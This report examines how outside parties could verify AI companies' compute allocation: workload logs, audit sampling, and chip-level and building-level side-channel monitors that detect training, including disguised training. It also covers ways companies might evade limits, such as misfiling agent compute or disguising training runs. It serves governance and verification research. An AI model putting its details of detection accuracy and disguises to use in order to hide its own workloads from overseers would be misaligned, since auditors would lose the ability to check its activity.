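Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, says the auditor must check both that the chips within view do what the developer claims and that the developer isn't using other chips out of view. Observation from outside helps only with the hidden chips, and not very precisely. Epoch AI's power estimates, most of which are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, could reveal an undeclared campus, but not undeclared chips amounting to a tenth of a campus. Delivery records from chip makers would be more precise. The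 United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists both the amount and the allocation of compute as verifiable now or soon, though the evidence for the amount is considerably stronger.

### A log of every job

Larsen and Dean propose workload accounting, in which each company keeps a database of what it used every block of chip-hours for, so that others can check. In their invented example, one row is a research job of 96,000 chip-hours that an employee started, and another is a customer's request that took 0.4 chip-hours. Every row gives the user, the type of chip and the time, and the other details depend on the kind of work.

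| Kind of work | Further details in the log |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, the agent that started the job (if one did), and any jobs or agents that the job started in turn |
| Inference for customers | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and whether the company later trains on the data |
| Inference for the company itself | The same, plus any research jobs that the model launched |
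| Monitoring | Model, number of tokens, transcript, and the work under observation |

The log omits transcripts where the company has promised not to keep them.

The links between agents and jobs would distinguish Alder from Birch. At Alder most research jobs would be linked to an employee and no agent, while at Birch nearly all of them would lead back to an agent. A link doesn't show who chose the experiment, since an engineer can tell an agent to launch forty runs that the engineer designed. But an auditor could follow the link to the agent's entry and read the transcript. The engineer chose the experiments if they listed forty settings to try, and the agent chose them if the engineer asked only for a cheaper way to train the model.

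Larsen and Dean designed the log to support limits on research compute, so the public would see only shares of compute by purpose, not these links. With little extra work, the auditor could also use the same database to calculate the share of research chip-hours spent on experiments that agents chose.

### From chip-hours to published shares

Companies use several kinds of chip, so they have to convert chip-hours into one unit, such as H100-equivalents, before adding them up. The conversion rate can change the result considerably. If a company uses 100,000 hours of a new chip for research and 100,000 hours of H100s for customers, research takes 67% of the total when the new chip counts as two H100s and 75% when it counts as three. Both rates might be defensible, because a chip can be three times as fast as an H100 at arithmetic but only twice as fast at reading from memory, and some jobs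 depend more on one than on the other. Larsen and Dean want companies to publish their rates, which would at least show when a rate changed.

The company then sorts the jobs, partly with AI and partly by hand. Capabilities research covers experimenting on algorithms and data, generating and filtering training data, training stronger models, and running internal inference that supports any of these. The company also estimates its idle capacity, including spare chips, downtime and new racks not yet in use.

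In Larsen and Dean's example of a company that is not trying to slow down, capabilities research takes 66% of compute. This seems to be the 64% in the research slice plus 2% that serves customers but produces data the company trains on. If the company slows down, capabilities research takes 20%. Customers then get 51% of compute instead of 19%, and misuse filters and other research each get 11% instead of 4%.

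Cutting capabilities research's share of chips from 66% to 20% would leave it with 30% of its former chips, and would slow Birch more than Alder. Alder's human researchers would keep working, so with Redwood's weights of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute, its algorithmic progress would fall to about 58% of its old speed. Birch's agents also need chips, so it would lose labour as well as experiments, and its progress would fall to about 30%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, but they say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

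They suggest publishing the shares every two weeks. That would suit a model like Birch's, which is updated weekly, much better than California's quarterly summaries would. Each report would describe the method, give the conversion rates, estimate the error and list any discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, so that other experts could judge whether the company had categorised them correctly. These would be chosen at random, with projects that used more compute more likely to be picked.

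The reports could start as part of the framework that SB 53 already requires and later move into financial filings, where a false statement carries more liability. Larsen and Dean expect chief executives and boards to check their own companies more carefully once they are answerable for the number. They acknowledge that this wouldn't stop executives who are willing to lie or employees who hide their work from leadership.

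### Where capabilities research ends

Larsen and Dean admit that they can't give a crisp definition of capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, want a definition that meets three conditions:

- Limiting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially.
- It should still do so when companies adjust or relabel their work to escape the limit.
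- Reasonable experts should mostly agree on how it classifies a given activity.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities research would meet all three. Westover and Sheffield still prefer a narrower definition, because under one a company could spend its remaining compute on safety research, and because serving customers spreads both power and knowledge of what the models can do.

AI agents that do safety research are hard to classify under any narrower definition. For example, Anthropic had Claude agents study how weak supervisors can train strong models. The purpose was safety, since people may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves. But a method that gets nearly full performance out of a strong model under weak supervision would also help a company train better models wherever correct answers are scarce.

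Larsen and Dean would count such a project as capabilities research, because they count any project that benefits capabilities. Westover and Sheffield also think it is better to count too much than too little. They would exempt "narrow safety activities", but suggest dropping the exemption if it proves too hard to apply.

Counting too much work toward a compute limit could reduce safety research. A company close to its limit would have to choose between an experiment on training methods and a safety project that counts against the same allowance, and it would often choose the experiment. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of a company that splits its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. Among the fixed-share rules in the model, committing to a share before anyone knows how well safety research will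 work has little downside, unless the safety work also advances capabilities. The overlap between safety and capabilities work therefore matters both for choosing a rule and for deciding what counts toward the limit.

Westover and Sheffield treat activities that use very little compute as negligible, which is reasonable if experiments set the pace of research. But agents that read results and choose the next experiment may need only a small share of the chips. Their work would then hardly affect the published figure, even though it is the clearest sign that a developer has become a Birch.

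### A misfiled slice and the audit

Suppose a company limits capabilities research to 20% of its compute and splits that evenly between experiments and the agents that write code and interpret results. It then moves chips from serving customers to the agents, raising their share of its compute from 10% to 13%, and counts the extra three points as safety research, by mistake or otherwise. It publishes 20% when the correct figure is 23%. Its capabilities research has 30% more agent labour than readers would infer from the report, which makes research about 9% faster if labour has a weight of one third. Readers couldn't spot the growth because the example charts have no separate slice for internal inference.

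The random sample of projects would help to detect misfiling. If other research really took 11% of compute but appeared to take 14% because three points of capabilities research were misfiled under it, about six of the 30 published descriptions should come from the misfiled work. Somebody would still have to recognise that work as capabilities research from a short description, which is hardest in boundary cases.

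Larsen and Dean argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies under a limit would have strong reasons to evade it. They argue that stronger auditing could keep the error at about 6% even under that pressure. If this means six points of the company's total compute, the true figure behind a published 20% could be as high as 26%, which is still easy to distinguish from 66%. But under a 15% cap, six extra points would be 40% more capabilities research than the rule allowed. The three misfiled points in the example would also fall within the margin of error.

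The 6% figure is an estimate for a proposed scheme, and real audits might do worse. The closest precedents are Anthropic's published count for a single week in July and METR's planned check on how the company divides its compute. Anthropic dropped that check midway.

The hidden chips Lifland describes can also belong to someone else. A company might rely on research done by another developer's model, or by its own public model running outside the log. Larsen and Dean therefore propose that each report state explicitly that the company isn't doing capabilities research on outside compute.

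### Measuring chips and power directly

An auditor who doubts the log can compare it with physical measurements, such as the current the chips draw. In training, a chip repeatedly runs the model to make predictions, works out how to correct them, and updates the model's numbers. Inference involves only the first step, so the two kinds of work draw current in different patterns.

Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe round the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They made 930 five-second recordings while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other kinds of program. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before, and the update phase was the clearest sign of training. They then tried to disguise training in four ways, which slowed it by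 28% to 69%. A detector hardened against such disguises caught at least 99% of the training disguised in three of these ways, without having seen the disguise in question before. It caught 48% to 88% of the training disguised in the fourth way, or at least 98% with an additional rule.

This approach depends on the auditor having examples of forbidden work. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the permitted work and flagged anything different. The test again used a single H200, with 23.4 hours of recordings. The monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The check can fail, sometimes without any sign, if the reference recording is incomplete or the operator has corrupted it.

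One false alarm in 8.8 hours is very good for one chip, but at that rate a site with 100,000 individually monitored chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. A working system would have to combine signals from many chips and require much stronger evidence before triggering an investigation. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, stresses that the two sides must agree beforehand on how to tell whether an alarm was caused by a technical fault or by cheating. An operator who can blame every anomaly on a malfunction can cheat more easily, and an agreement would soon collapse if inspectors treated every bug as a violation.

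Nvidia chips also have built-in counters for quantities such as power, temperature and memory use. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of these counters once a second on nine chip models and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. On the hardest disguised workloads, accuracy fell to between 43% and 87%. Their method wrongly flagged about 3% of non-training work as training. If only one recording in a hundred contained hidden training, about three in four flags would be false.

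The counters need no new equipment, so they are attractive where a developer rents its chips and the cloud provider can read the counters. At its own site, the developer controls the software that reports the counters, so a regulator would need tamper-resistant chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) examines a more ambitious chip feature, verifiable confidential computing. Confidential computing runs a program in a protected part of the chip, which can issue a signed statement of what it ran without revealing the data.

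A meter on a whole building would be simpler to install. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute and then exchange results in step, about once a second, and the building's power use rises and falls with them. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated this rhythm and tracked it with a method used in sonar and gravitational-wave research to follow drifting signals. The method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The most effective of eight disguises hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still detected at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much compute to train the model equally well. Kimpson and colleagues have not tried the method on a real data centre. They also warn that it detects a regular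 rhythm, which some other loads share, rather than training itself.

These measurements could enforce a ban on large training runs, but they would reveal very little about automated research. Research agents run inference, as chatbots do, so a building full of them would look like one that serves customers. The experiments are training runs at both Alder and Birch. The building meter would be even less useful for detecting these experiments. The simulated data centre runs eight small training and fine-tuning jobs in the background whether or not the large run is present, so the tracker has to ignore the kind of work that fills most of a research cluster's time.

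### Network taps, inspectors and records

Network traffic carries more information than power does, since it includes the requests and results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which taps copy the traffic of a developer's servers into a separate environment that both sides have secured. The environment reruns some of the work to check that the results match, and releases only a report in a format both sides agreed in advance. The developer keeps its methods secret, and the auditor doesn't have to trust the developer's chips. The paper presents only a design, and much depends on physical security around the equipment.

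Such a system could in principle show who directs the research. If an agent's output contains the command that launched an experiment, and the traffic shows what the agent received beforehand, the auditor can reconstruct the decision much as with Larsen and Dean's log. The agreed report would have to include a line on who directs the research, because a report that gave only the totals for training and inference would look the same for Alder and Birch.

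| Method | How far it has got | Could it tell AI-directed from human-directed research? |
|---|---|---|
| Workload log with an outside audit | Proposal | Yes, if the auditor can follow links between agents and jobs |
| Current probe on a chip | Tests on one H200 | No, it separates training from inference |
| Counters built into chips | Tests on nine chip models, without the protection against tampering | No, for the same reason |
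| Power meter on a building | Simulation | No, it detects large training runs |
| Network taps with rerun work | Proposed design | Perhaps, if the agreed report covers who launched each job |
| Inspectors on site | METR's visit to Anthropic in 2026 | Yes, with access to records and staff |

Inspection is the only method on the list that anyone has already used to study automated research inside a developer. The physical methods also need inspectors. Gargiulo and Kulp think an outside probe would probably require a regulator's staff to monitor the site continuously.

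To find out who directs the work, an inspector could draw 100 research jobs at random from the log, weighted by chip-hours, and trace each back to whoever chose the experiment by reading the transcript or asking the employee in charge. That would give the share of the work that agents chose to within about ten percentage points. Anthropic's task gradings could also be checked by random sample, and the evaluators Anthropic plans to embed, who are to come from several organisations, could do both checks.

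The sample would be reliable only if the log was complete. Sensors could help an inspector most in checking this, because a probe on a chip that the log lists as idle would show whether it was working. Staff interviews could reveal projects missing from the log, although the dispute over the dismissed OpenAI researchers shows that employees may have reason to be careful about what they tell an outside evaluator.

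Most of the verification equipment is still at the stage of laboratory tests or earlier. Fist and colleagues recommend that the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation lead a consortium with industry to build and deploy verification tools, lend out hardware for testing, and coordinate the construction of one fully verifiable data centre. They also want the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency and the National Science Foundation to fund verification research. Developers could start keeping workload logs sooner, because they already need similar records to schedule their own jobs. They would mainly need to add a record of which agent started each job and let someone from outside read the logs.
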